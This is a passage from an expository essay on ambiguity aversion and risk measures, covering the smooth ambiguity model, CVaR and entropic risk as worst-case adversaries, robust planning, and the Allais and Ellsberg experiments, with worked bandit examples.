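In a variant, the construction urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. The agent then learns that at least 20 have label b and at least 20 have label g. This should make a bet on blue more attractive, because its odds are now less uncertain. But b and g are still symmetric, and r is as likely as before, so μ gives each label a probability of one third before and after the news. The model can fit the change only by altering φ, which was supposed to be a fixed trait. Epstein concludes that economists can't measure φ in urn experiments and then use it to explain share prices, as some have done.

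Epstein also imagines that someone announces the proportions of the labels, and they match the agent's μ exactly. The agent has no reason to change its beliefs or tastes, so it still prefers red to blue, even though it now knows all the probabilities. Its supposed ambiguity aversion is then a failure to reduce an ordinary compound lottery, which he considers a mistake.

### The reply from the model's authors

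Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, answer that Epstein chose the wrong hypotheses. The agent doesn't know the composition of the construction urn, so each hypothesis should be a possible composition, while a draw from that urn is an ordinary random event.

Their version of the construction urn has six balls, two of them labelled r. The number of b labels ranges from 0 to 4, which gives five hypotheses. Label r has a probability of 1/3 under all of them, while the probability of b ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of blue from 1/9 to 5/9. Any strictly concave φ, with weights that are symmetric between b and g, now produces the Ellsberg choices for both colours and labels. The preference is stronger for labels because their probabilities vary more across the hypotheses.

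For each bet, the table gives the known chance of winning that the agent finds equally good, if φ(x) = −exp(−10x) and the agent gives equal weight to every composition still possible.

| Bet | Agent knows there are two r labels | Agent also knows there is at least one b and one g | Agent knows there are two of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Blue | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
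| Label b | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

By design, new information changes μ but not φ. When the agent knows the composition, only one hypothesis remains and the model becomes expected utility. The agent then reduces the two draws correctly, so Epstein's objection that it makes a mistake no longer applies.

The reply works, but it makes the result depend more on how the modeller describes the problem. Suppose a fair coin has set U's probability to 0.4 or 0.8. The coin belongs in the inner step, where the agent averages ordinary chances, so U is worth 0.6. If the even weights are instead only the agent's best guess, they belong in the outer step, and U is worth 0.4675 at α = 10. The formula contains the same numbers in both cases, so the modeller has to decide which probabilities the agent knows and which it has merely assumed.

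Epstein anticipated part of this reply. He argues that if the construction urn exists only in the agent's mind, enlarging the description of the problem makes the assumption about second-order acts untestable. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the agent's supposed knowledge about an imaginary urn is equally hard to observe. They would include everything relevant that the agent knows in the description, and fix the description before seeing the choices. This makes the model testable when the urns are real, but it helps less when nobody else can inspect the agent's hypotheses.

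They also deny that the model treats hypotheses as if their odds were known. A bet that pays 1 if U's probability is 0.8 has even odds according to μ, but an agent with α = 10 values it at only 0.07. The agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on either hypothesis, which is the pattern in Ellsberg's two-urn problem.

### Hedging between independent unknowns

Epstein's other thought experiment avoids second-order acts. Two people who have never been in contact each fill an urn with 50 balls, each red or blue. Epstein suggests that an ambiguity-averse agent could be indifferent between betting on red from urn 1, betting on red from urn 2, and letting a fair coin choose between these bets, because the urns are unrelated and neither bet offsets the other. The agent should still prefer a coin toss between red and blue from the same urn, which wins with probability exactly ½, to a coin toss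 between blue from urn 1 and red from urn 2. He proves that no smooth model with a concave φ allows this combination of preferences, while the worst-case rule does.

Klibanoff and colleagues accept the second preference and reject the indifference. Spreading a bet over two independent unknowns makes a very bad overall probability less likely, just as spreading money over independent investments reduces risk. A second arm might have its own unknown probability, independent of U's and also equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If a coin chooses between this arm and U, the overall probability of a reward is 0.4 a quarter of the time, 0.6 half the time and 0.8 a quarter of the time. At α = 10, the smooth agent values the coin flip at 0.51, compared with 0.47 for either arm alone. The worst-case agent values all three options at 0.4, because both arms might have a probability of 0.4. If the two arms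 must have the same probability, the smooth agent gains nothing from the coin either.

Epstein replies that an agent would value this kind of diversification even if μ were a known distribution, so valuing it again reflects a failure of reduction. Klibanoff and colleagues answer, as before, that a known distribution belongs in the inner step. They cite an experiment in which ambiguity-averse people tended to value the mixture. Their intuition seems better for an agent that partly trusts its weights. An agent with no basis for judging whether both arms are bad has less reason to count on diversification.

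### Risk measures on a posterior

The outer step can apply a risk measure instead of averaging φ. A learning agent can keep a posterior over environments, compute each arm's expected reward in every environment, and apply the risk measure to the distribution of those expected rewards. If the measure is entropic risk, the result is exactly the smooth model with an exponential φ and the parameter t in place of α.

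CVaR works too. If m(P) is an arm's expected reward under P, the outer CVaR at level a is

max over b of { b − (1/a) Σ μ(P) max(b − m(P), 0) }.

For any fixed b, this is an average of a concave function of m(P), which has slope 1/a below b and is flat above it. For each arm, the agent picks the b that gives the highest value. The rule therefore has the same structure as the smooth model, but its outer function has a kink and depends on the arm. At a = 1, the rule gives the Bayesian mean. When a is no larger than the weight on the worst candidate, it gives the worst-case value. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the value by ten, so the rule is equally cautious at all stakes, unlike the exponential rule.

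Klibanoff and colleagues suggested in their original paper that the outer expected-utility assumption could probably be relaxed. They suspected that the agent would still need probabilities over the hypotheses, and attitudes to risk over hypotheses that can be compared with its attitudes to risk over lotteries.

The next table shows an agent that starts with equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8 and sees U give a reward several times in a row. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each reward.

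| Rewards seen | Mean | Exponential φ, α = 10 | Outer CVaR at 25% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

After three rewards, both cautious posterior rules rank U above G. The worst-case rule doesn't, because the data are still possible if U's probability is 0.4. But an agent that used either posterior rule to choose its own actions would start with G and never see those rewards, unless it also had a reason to explore.

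These agents differ in the order of their steps from the risk-averse learners described earlier, which average their hypotheses first and so are indifferent between G and U for a single round.

An agent can also be cautious about both outcomes and hypotheses. As shown earlier, an agent that computes CVaR at 50% within each hypothesis and averages the results prefers U to G. If it applies an outer CVaR at 50% instead of averaging, U's value falls to 0 and it prefers G. Caution about outcomes alone can therefore make an agent seek ambiguity.

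When an agent commits to many rounds, ordinary risk aversion about the total gives nearly the same result as the outer rule. If the agent must play U for 1,000 rounds, the luck of individual rounds mostly cancels out, and the total will be close to either 400 or 800. The CVaR of that total at 25% is about 388, or 0.39 per round, close to the outer CVaR of 0.4.

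## The case that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are one thing

Caution about a long-run total and caution about hypotheses can give U almost the same value. Some researchers think this is because an agent that dislikes variable rewards and an agent that distrusts its own probabilities are the same agent described in two ways. Under most standard risk measures, the value a cautious agent gives an arm equals an ordinary average, taken after an imaginary adversary has shifted the arm's probabilities against the agent.

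### CVaR as a worst-case average

Let P be an arm's reference distribution, meaning the agent's best estimate of its reward distribution. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the identity for a finite number of outcomes:

CVaR_a(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q(x) ≤ P(x)/a for every outcome x }.

Here the adversary can choose any probability distribution Q that multiplies the original probability of each outcome by at most 1/a. When a = 1, the adversary can't change any of the probabilities, so the value is the mean.

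The proof is short. For any threshold b and any permitted Q,

E_Q[X] ≥ b − E_Q[max(b − X, 0)] ≥ b − (1/a) E_P[max(b − X, 0)].

The first step holds because X is never less than b − max(b − X, 0), and the second because Q(x) is at most P(x)/a. At the best b, the right-hand side is the usual formula for CVaR, so no permitted Q gives an average below CVaR. The adversary can reach this value by multiplying the probability of the worst outcome by 1/a, then the next worst, and so on until the total is 1. The result is the reward distribution within the worst fraction a of cases.

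For G at a level of 25%, the limits on the probabilities of 1 and 0 are 2.4 and 1.6. Both exceed 1, so the set contains every success probability from 0 to 1. The adversary picks 0, so G is worth 0. At higher levels, the limits begin to constrain the set.

| CVaR level | Success probabilities the adversary can choose for G | CVaR of G |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 to 1 | 0.20 |
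| 75% | 0.47 to 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.60 only | 0.60 |

At a level of two thirds, the range is 0.4 to 0.9 and G is worth 0.4. A worst-case agent would also value U at 0.4. Someone who saw only this value could not tell whether the agent dislikes zeros or doubts the odds.

CVaR is one of many measures with this property. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) cites the general theorem that every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected reward over some closed convex set of distributions, which has the same form as maxmin expected utility. A measure is coherent if an arm that yields less reward in every case never scores higher, adding a sure amount to the reward raises the score by that amount, scaling the rewards scales the score equally, and diversifying never incurs a penalty.

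### Entropic risk as a worst case with a penalty

For entropic risk, the adversary can choose any distribution over the outcomes that P allows, but pays for moving away from P. The price is the KL divergence, another name for relative entropy:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

The identity is

−(1/t) ln E_P[exp(−tX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/t) KL(Q‖P) }.

To prove it, define a tilted distribution Q* that multiplies each P(x) by exp(−tx) and divides by E_P[exp(−tX)], so that the probabilities add up to 1. Low rewards gain weight and high rewards lose it. Putting Q* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for every Q,

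E_Q[X] + (1/t) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/t) ln E_P[exp(−tX)] + (1/t) KL(Q‖Q*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q* and equals the entropic risk.

For G at t = 2, the tilted success probability is

0.6e⁻² / (0.4 + 0.6e⁻²) ≈ 0.169.

The KL divergence from 0.6 to 0.169 is about 0.394, so the penalty is 0.197. Adding the expected reward of 0.169 gives 0.366, the same as the direct formula. If the adversary pushed the success probability to 0, the penalty alone would be 0.458, which is more than 0.366.

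Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* mistakenly gives the penalty a weight of t instead of 1/t, which would make G worth 0.54. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) have the correct weight in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*. They also quote the general theorem behind the identity, that a risk measure equals the lowest sum of an expected reward and a penalty exactly when it is convex. A convex measure must have every property of a coherent measure except scaling with the stakes. The lowest sum has the same form as variational preferences, with rewards in place of utilities.

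Mean-variance risk aversion is an exception. A mean-variance agent may turn down a free 10% chance of a reward, but no worst-case agent would, because the chance's expected value is at least 0 under every distribution.

### One formula, applied to rewards or to hypotheses

The unifying view is most convincing when the same formula produces both kinds of caution. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) starts with an agent that has a prior over hypotheses and a reward distribution under each one. It then poses two problems in which an adversary changes these probabilities, subject to the same KL penalty. In the first, the adversary can change the whole joint distribution of hypotheses and rewards. Only the overall reward distribution affects the agent's utility, so the solution is entropic risk applied to that distribution.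 In the second, the adversary can change only the prior, and the solution is the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential φ.

The table applies both to the three arms with t = 10 and equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8 for U.

| What the adversary can change | S | G | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint distribution of hypotheses and rewards | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The prior only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the adversary raises the weight on 0.4 from 50% to 98%. U's expected reward falls to 0.407, and the penalty adds 0.060. G has only one hypothesis, so the adversary has no weight to shift.

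Kosoy describes the worst-case rule in similar terms. A decision made with a credal set has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game, and she treats the opponent in that game as a representation of "risk-aversion with respect to the 'Knightian' (unquantifiable) part of the uncertainty" rather than a real player. In her account, ambiguity aversion is a type of risk aversion. But her opponent controls only the part of the uncertainty that the agent can't quantify, while the CVaR adversary can also change odds that the agent knows.

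### Planning over many steps

Computer scientists have used the identities to connect two branches of planning that developed separately: robust Markov decision processes, where the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a set, and risk-sensitive ones, where it knows the probabilities and applies a risk measure.

Osogami proved that a risk-averse agent and a robust agent have the same optimal action in every state if the risk-averse agent applies CVaR at level a afresh at each step and the robust agent's adversary can multiply each probability by up to 1/a. He extended this to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, and proved a similar result for an agent with exponential utility and an adversary with a KL penalty. Robust problems can be hard to solve, but these take little more computation than maximizing the expected reward, because the agent only has to compute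 a risk measure at each step instead of a mean.

An adversary with a fresh budget at every step is very powerful. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies CVaR to the total instead, and shows that this corresponds to an adversary with one budget for the whole sequence. The adversary can multiply the probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path must not exceed 1/a.

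Suppose an agent must play the same arm twice, and the level is 50%. Two plays of S give 0.6. Two plays of G give two zeros with probability 0.16. An adversary whose budget renews at each play can double the chance of a zero each time, which raises the probability of two zeros to 0.64 and lowers the expected total to 0.4. With a single budget for both plays, the adversary can only double the probability of two zeros to 0.32, and the expected total is 0.68. The agent therefore prefers S in the first case and G in the second.

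The identity for a single choice can also mislead an agent that has to choose later. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that tracks how much of the budget remains, and many later papers adopted it. Hau and colleagues showed that it can fail, however finely it divides the possible budgets. It can fail because the agent is supposed to choose a plan before the adversary responds, but the algorithm lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has divided the budget.

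For example, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a sure 0.4 or has to choose between S and G, and the level is again 50%. A plan to choose S has a CVaR of 0.3, and a plan to choose G has one of 0.24. The algorithm computes 0.34, which no plan achieves. It also treats S and G as equally good when the agent has to choose, so it may return the worse plan.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) give an example in which no single policy based on the current state and the remaining budget is optimal for every starting level of caution. They recommend training a separate policy for each level. The identity itself still holds for every fixed policy.

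Zhang and colleagues extended the equivalence to all convex risk measures by defining risk step by step. Their result uses one penalty for all policies, whereas in some earlier results the adversary's set had to change with the agent's policy, which made the robust problem unusual. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust planning, lists several similar results, including one for methods that add a regularizing term to the agent's objective.

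### A single adversary for luck and ignorance

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the example of a navigation system that starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. It can learn this as it drives, but traffic lights and pedestrians will still cause random delays. A taxi passenger who arrives an hour late doesn't much care whether busy roads or random delays were the cause. The longest journeys usually combine a bad traffic day with bad luck at the lights, so a system that guards against only one of them will miss some of the worst cases.

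Their agent has a prior over environments and maximizes the CVaR of its total reward at level a. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing expected total reward against an adversary that can change both the prior and the transition probabilities within each environment. Together, these changes can multiply the probability of any history by at most 1/a. For example, if the adversary makes a bad environment twice as likely and a bad event within it three times as likely, the combined factor is six, which is allowed only if 1/a is at least six.

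We can see the effect on a single play of U, with equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8 and a level of 50%.

| What the adversary can change | Value of U |
|---|---|
| The weights on the hypotheses | 0.4 |
| The rewards under each hypothesis | 0.3 |
| Both, with a shared budget | 0.2 |

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the first kind of caution, an outer CVaR, which guards against bad environments but not against bad luck within them. Rigter and colleagues' agent guards against both without a second rule. Their algorithm for finding the agent's policy did much better than the alternatives on two test problems, although Hau and colleagues point out that it extends the method of Chow and colleagues without a proof.

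*One Risk to Rule Them All* applies the idea to learning from a fixed set of past data. A program that learns this way tends to choose actions absent from the data, because nothing in the data corrects its overestimates of their value. Designers usually add a safeguard against this, and a separate risk measure if they also want the program to avoid variable rewards. Rigter and colleagues use one risk measure for both. They train several models on the same data, average them into one, and apply the measure to its predictions. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ, so the averaged prediction is widely spread and the risk measure penalizes it.

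In a simple case with normal distributions, the variance of the prediction is proportional to

σ_A² + σ_E²,

where σ_A measures the randomness within each model and σ_E the disagreement between models. The method performed well on standard benchmarks without randomness, and beat earlier methods on risk-sensitive tasks with randomness. This is good evidence that one mechanism can be enough in practice, at least when the designer wants the program to avoid both kinds of uncertainty.

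### Equal odds, equal treatment

An agent of this kind uses only the sum of the two variances, so it is exactly as cautious about an action with σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 as about one with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 3. For one play of U, the shared-budget adversary lowered the value to 0.2, which is also G's CVaR at 50%. The agent penalizes the uncertainty about U's odds no more than it penalizes the same amount of known randomness, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent penalizes that uncertainty more.

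The identities show that CVaR is the worst case over a set, but the level and the reference distribution fix that set completely. If the agent puts U at 0.6, G and U have the same reference distribution and therefore the same set, so no choice of level or of t will separate them. A credal set can separate them because it can contain a single probability for one arm and a range for another. In Kosoy's example, the probability of red is exactly ½ for the urn with known contents and ranges from ½ − s to ½ + s for the other urn, where 0 < s ≤ ½. With s = 0.1, a $100 bet on red is worth $50 from the first urn and $40 from the second.

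A worst-case formula is therefore not enough to make an agent ambiguity-averse. Strzalecki compares variational preferences with probabilistically sophisticated preferences, in which the agent bases its choices on probabilities. A CVaR agent's preferences are of both kinds. It can calculate its values with a set of distributions, but it derives the whole set from a single distribution.

A defender of the unifying view could reply that the agent may use a different level for each arm. For an arm that pays 1 or 0 with reference probability r, the CVaR set runs from 1 − (1 − r)/a to r/a. If these limits lie between 0 and 1, the width of the set is

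1/a − 1.

U's range of 0.4 to 0.8 has a width of 0.4, which requires a level of 5/7. With a reference probability of 4/7, the CVaR set is exactly 0.4 to 0.8. G's range has no width, so its level must be 1. These levels reproduce both ranges, but they now describe how precisely the agent knows each arm's odds instead of how much it dislikes low rewards. If the agent used 5/7 for every arm, it would value G at only 0.44.

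The version with two problems, from Hansen and Miao, does separate G from U, but like any smooth ambiguity model it depends on the probabilities the modeller assigns to the hypotheses. The two kinds of caution also respond differently when the agent evaluates outcomes over shorter intervals. For example, an investment might have random fluctuations around an unknown growth rate. If the agent evaluates it monthly, each month has a twelfth of the year's random variance, so twelve monthly adjustments for risk add up to the yearly one. But uncertainty about the growth rate contributes only 1/144 of its yearly variance to each month, so if we ignore learning, the twelve adjustments for ambiguity add up to only a twelfth of the yearly one. To keep the effect the same, Hansen and Miao increase the agent's ambiguity aversion as the intervals get shorter, by a factor of twelve in this case, and leave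 its risk aversion unchanged.

The CVaR adversary is also limited to multiplying probabilities, as Godbout and Durand note, so an outcome with probability zero stays impossible. The same is true of entropic risk. Under both measures, arm S is worth 0.3 at every level of caution, because 0.3 is its only outcome. A credal set avoids this limit, so an agent that suspects S might fail up to 10% of the time can include that possibility in the set and value S at 0.27. A CVaR agent would have to change its reference distribution to do the same.

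### A taste or a belief

The two sets also mean different things. "U pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8" is a claim about U that could be false. If U paid 900 times in 1,000 plays, the result would be about eight standard deviations above the 800 expected at a probability of 0.8, and the agent should give up the claim. "I care about the worst 25% of cases" describes the agent's preferences, so no number of plays could show that 25% is the wrong level.

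Bandit research reflects this distinction. Benac and Godin take the CVaR level as given, and their algorithms estimate only the distribution of losses. For the KL penalty, *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) shows how an economist can measure the weight by observing an agent's choices, whereas the agent learns U's probability by playing U.

The CVaR set for G is a way of calculating how much the agent dislikes zeros, not a set of probabilities it considers possible. At 25%, the set includes a success probability of 0. An agent that has seen G pay 600,000 times in a million plays doesn't believe that G never pays, yet its CVaR set is the same as it was before the first play.

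Chow and colleagues' result suggests another reading, in which the CVaR level expresses a belief about how wrong the model could be. Suppose a model estimates an arm's success probability at 0.6, and its designer thinks the model may understate the probability of either outcome by a factor of up to 4/3. The possible success probabilities then run from 0.47 to 0.80, the same set as for CVaR at 75%, and the arm is worth 0.47. Evidence can change the designer's belief. After a million plays with a success rate of 60%, the designer should allow for much less error, and the arm's value should rise to almost 0.6. An agent that uses 75% because it is averse to zeros has no reason to change its valuation of 0.47. The two agents use the same formula and make the same choice on the first day, so they differ only in how they respond to the data.

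The distinction is less clear for credal sets, because a mildly ambiguity-averse agent may act on a narrower range than its information supports, such as 0.5 to 0.7 for U. Evidence that the true probability is 0.45 would rule out that range as a description of U, but the agent never believed that description.

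## Which rules produce the Allais and Ellsberg choices

The Allais and Ellsberg problems help distinguish the rules because each compares two choices. In the Allais problem, people usually take the sure $1 million (1A) and the 10% chance of $5 million (2B). In the three-colour Ellsberg problem, they usually prefer red to black but black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.

### The Allais problem under each rule

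An agent that uses entropic risk ranks lotteries by expected utility with an exponential u. If u(0) = 0, it picks 1A only when 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5), and it picks 2A under the same condition. With money in millions of dollars, the condition holds when t is above about 2.4, so a very cautious agent picks 1A and 2A, and a less cautious one picks 1B and 2B.

CVaR comes closer to the usual choices. At a level of 10%, the worst cases for 1B are the 1% with no prize and another 9% with $1 million, so its CVaR is $0.9 million and the agent picks 1A. But 2A and 2B both pay nothing in their worst 10% of cases, so the agent is indifferent between them. No level makes the agent strictly prefer both 1A and 2B. Up to 89%, it is still indifferent between 2A and 2B. Between 89% and 90%, it picks 1A and 2A. From 90% upward, the CVaR of A minus the CVaR of B is (3.61 − 4a)/a million dollars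 in both pairs, where a is the level written as a fraction, so the agent makes the same choice in each.

Adding a little of the mean breaks the tie. Suppose an agent gives 10% weight to the mean and 90% to CVaR at 10%. In millions of dollars, 1A is worth 1 and the other lotteries are worth

1B: 0.1 × 1.39 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.949

2A: 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.011

2B: 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.050.

The agent picks 1A and 2B, as people usually do, for any weight on the mean above zero and below about 20%. In the first pair, the 1% chance of nothing lowers 1B's CVaR by a tenth, which outweighs its higher mean. In the second pair, both CVaRs are zero, so the agent picks 2B for its higher mean.

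A mean-variance agent also violates independence, but in the opposite direction from the usual pattern. It picks 1A if its risk tolerance γ is below about 3.7, and 2B only if γ is above about 5.5, so at γ = 4.5 it picks 1B and 2A.

In the Allais problem the agent knows the odds, so maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model rank the gambles the same way expected utility does. Maxmin takes the minimum over a credal set that contains only one distribution. The smooth model applies φ to a single expected utility for each gamble, and since φ is increasing, the ranking doesn't change. Neither rule can produce the usual Allais choices, whatever the shape of u.

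### Why one prior cannot give the Ellsberg choices

The earlier argument against a single prior in the Ellsberg problem assumed expected utility. It also works for law-invariant rules that violate independence, provided the agent strictly prefers better odds of winning the same prize.

Let R, B and Y be the agent's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Every bet in the problem pays the same prize or nothing, so under a law-invariant rule its value V(p) depends only on the probability p of winning. V(p) increases with p because the agent prefers better odds. If the agent prefers red to black, then V(R) > V(B), so R > B. It follows that R + Y > B + Y, and so V(R + Y) > V(B + Y). The agent therefore prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, which is the opposite of the usual choice.

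CVaR at 10% doesn't quite meet the condition, because it values all four bets at zero. But it never ranks worse odds above better ones, so an agent using it can't strictly prefer the usual bet in both choices.

Mean-variance can violate the condition. Suppose the prize is 1 and an agent with γ = 0.2 assigns probabilities of 1/3 to red, 0.4 to black and about 0.27 to yellow. It scores red at −0.156 and black at −0.160, and it scores black-or-yellow at −0.089 and red-or-yellow at −0.120. The agent makes both Ellsberg choices with a single prior, but only because it prefers red to black even though black is slightly more likely to win. It would also prefer yellow to red, so its choices would no longer fit the pattern if black and yellow swapped places.

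In the table, Allais values are in millions of dollars and the Ellsberg prize counts as 1. Rules with a single prior assign probability 1/3 each to black and yellow. The smooth rule gives equal weight to every possible mix of black and yellow balls. The smooth and worst-case rules both use u(x) = x.

| Rule | 1A and 1B | 2A and 2B | Red and black | Black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow | Usual pattern |
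|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 < 1.39 | 0.11 < 0.50 | 0.33 = 0.33 | 0.67 = 0.67 | Neither |
| Entropic risk, t = 5 | 1 > 0.83 | 0.023 > 0.021 | 0.08 = 0.08 | 0.22 = 0.22 | Neither |
| Mean-variance, γ = 4.5 | 4.5 < 4.8 | 0.40 > 0 | 1.28 = 1.28 | 2.78 = 2.78 | Neither |
| CVaR at 10% | 1 > 0.9 | 0 = 0 | 0 = 0 | 0 = 0 | Neither |
| 10% mean, 90% CVaR at 10% | 1 > 0.949 | 0.011 < 0.050 | 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.07 = 0.07 | Allais |
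| Worst-case expected reward | 1 < 1.39 | 0.11 < 0.50 | 0.33 > 0 | 0.67 > 0.33 | Ellsberg |
| Smooth, α = 10 | 1 < 1.39 | 0.11 < 0.50 | 0.33 > 0.19 | 0.67 > 0.52 | Ellsberg |
| Worst case of the mean-CVaR mix | 1 > 0.949 | 0.011 < 0.050 | 0.03 > 0 | 0.07 > 0.03 | Both |

The agent in the last row computes the mean-CVaR mix under every distribution in its credal set and takes the lowest result. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, give axioms for a general rule of this type. Their agent uses several priors when it doesn't know the odds. When it does know them, it applies each of a set of distortions to the probabilities and takes the lowest resulting value. The rule follows mainly from a single axiom about hedging, which covers both known and unknown odds.

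### What the choices can diagnose

The usual Allais choices rule out expected utility over known odds, but they don't test for risk aversion, because a risk-averse agent may not make them. An entropic agent with t = 5 plays S instead of G, yet it makes neither the usual Allais choices nor the usual Ellsberg choices. An agent with the mean-CVaR mix also plays S but does make the usual Allais choices, so the Allais problem distinguishes the two agents.

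The Ellsberg choices are equally uninformative about risk aversion. The worst-case agent makes them, yet it ranks S last. The choices do rule out any agent that reduces its uncertainty to one probability per bet and prefers better odds, but they don't show what the agent does instead. It might use a credal set, or it might have a second-order prior and a concave φ. It might also have a second-order prior but fail to combine the probabilities correctly, a possibility the economist Uzi Segal explored.

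### Segal's two-stage account

Segal (1987), in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*, treats a bet with unknown odds as a two-stage lottery. The first stage picks a hypothesis, and the second picks the outcome. His agent has a probability for every hypothesis, and it applies its rule for known odds once at each stage instead of multiplying the probabilities of the two stages together.

That rule, now usually called rank-dependent utility, distorts probabilities. If the possible outcomes are x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, a lottery is worth

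u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] f(probability of at least xᵢ),

where the sum starts at i = 2 and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p, this is expected utility. A convex f gives less weight to good outcomes. CVaR and the mean-CVaR mix both have this form, with u(x) = x.

Take f(p) = p² and u(x) = √x, with money in millions. In the first Allais pair, 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth

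0.99² + (√5 − 1) × 0.1² ≈ 0.992.

In the second, 2A is worth 0.012 and 2B is worth 0.022. The agent picks 1A and 2B, as people usually do.

The agent can now evaluate arm U, with equal weights on success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8:

1. It evaluates U under each hypothesis. The results are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64.
2. It treats these values as the outcomes of a fair coin toss and applies the rule again. The result is 0.16 + (0.64 − 0.16) × 0.5² = 0.28.

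G has no first stage, so it is worth 0.6² = 0.36 and the agent prefers it to U. An agent that reduced the two stages to one would also value U at 0.36. The agent that applied CVaR at 50% within each hypothesis and then across hypotheses followed the same kind of rule and also preferred G to U.

The three-colour problem works similarly. Suppose the agent considers 0, 30 and 60 black balls equally likely. It values a bet on red at 0.11 and a bet on black at 0.09, but a bet on black-or-yellow at 0.44 and one on red-or-yellow at 0.32. One prior and one distortion of probabilities produce the usual choices in both the Allais and Ellsberg problems. On this account, ambiguity aversion is the same attitude that produces the Allais choices, applied to a lottery over lotteries.

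Some rules that produce the Allais choices do not produce both Ellsberg choices. If the agent applies the mean-CVaR mix twice, with the same three compositions, it prefers red to black but is indifferent between the other two bets. Segal's result requires f to be convex and to satisfy two conditions on how its slope changes in proportion to its value. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) show that when f meets these requirements, the account also handles later examples by Mark Machina. Those examples are difficult to explain with Choquet expected utility, a theory that replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do.

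If Segal is right, an agent that can multiply probabilities has no reason to be ambiguity-averse. People who reduce compound lotteries should then be indifferent between known and unknown odds, which experimenters can test.

### Halevy's four urns

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people to bet on red or black from each of four urns with ten balls. The first held five of each colour, and the second held an unknown mix. For the third, the experimenter drew a number from 0 to 10 to decide how many balls would be red. For the fourth, a draw with even odds decided whether the balls were all red or all black. Participants chose their colours and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

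The last two urns are compound lotteries with known odds, and both give a winning probability of exactly ½. The table shows how different rules value them. Only values within the same row are comparable.

| Rule | Five red, five black | Number of reds drawn from 0 to 10 | All red or all black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility or maxmin expected utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-stage rule, f(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
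| Smooth formula applied to known odds, α = 10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Under the two-stage rule, the all-or-nothing urn is as good as the five-five urn, because only one of its two stages is uncertain. The smooth formula gives it the lowest value, because its two possible compositions are furthest apart. Klibanoff and his co-authors would put known odds in the inner step of their model, which makes the three urns equal again. The last row therefore describes someone who treats known odds over compositions as ambiguous.

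Halevy tested 104 people with a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn and another 38 with a prize of 20. On average, the first group priced the five-five urn at $1.06, the two compound urns at $0.93 and $0.95, and the unknown urn at $0.88. Across both groups, 23 people gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of them also gave that price for the unknown urn. Of the 114 people who priced the unknown urn differently from the five-five urn, 113 failed to reduce the compound lotteries. Halevy concluded that this failure underlies the Ellsberg choices.

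No single theory, including Segal's, fitted most of the participants. Halevy classified 58 of the 142 as following the two-stage rule, 58 as following the pattern in the last row, 25 as fitting expected utility and one as fitting maxmin. These counts include 47 people whose prices matched none of the theories exactly. Halevy assumed that they had made errors and assigned each to the nearest theory.

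### Later experiments

In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) repeated the comparison with 115 students and a €50 prize. They added a third compound lottery that resembled the way they had filled the ambiguous urn. Of the students, 75 came from an elite engineering school. The link between the two attitudes was weaker than in Halevy's data. Of the 17 people who reduced all the compound lotteries, four were ambiguity-averse, all of them engineers. Of the 30 people who were neutral to ambiguity, 17 failed to reduce.

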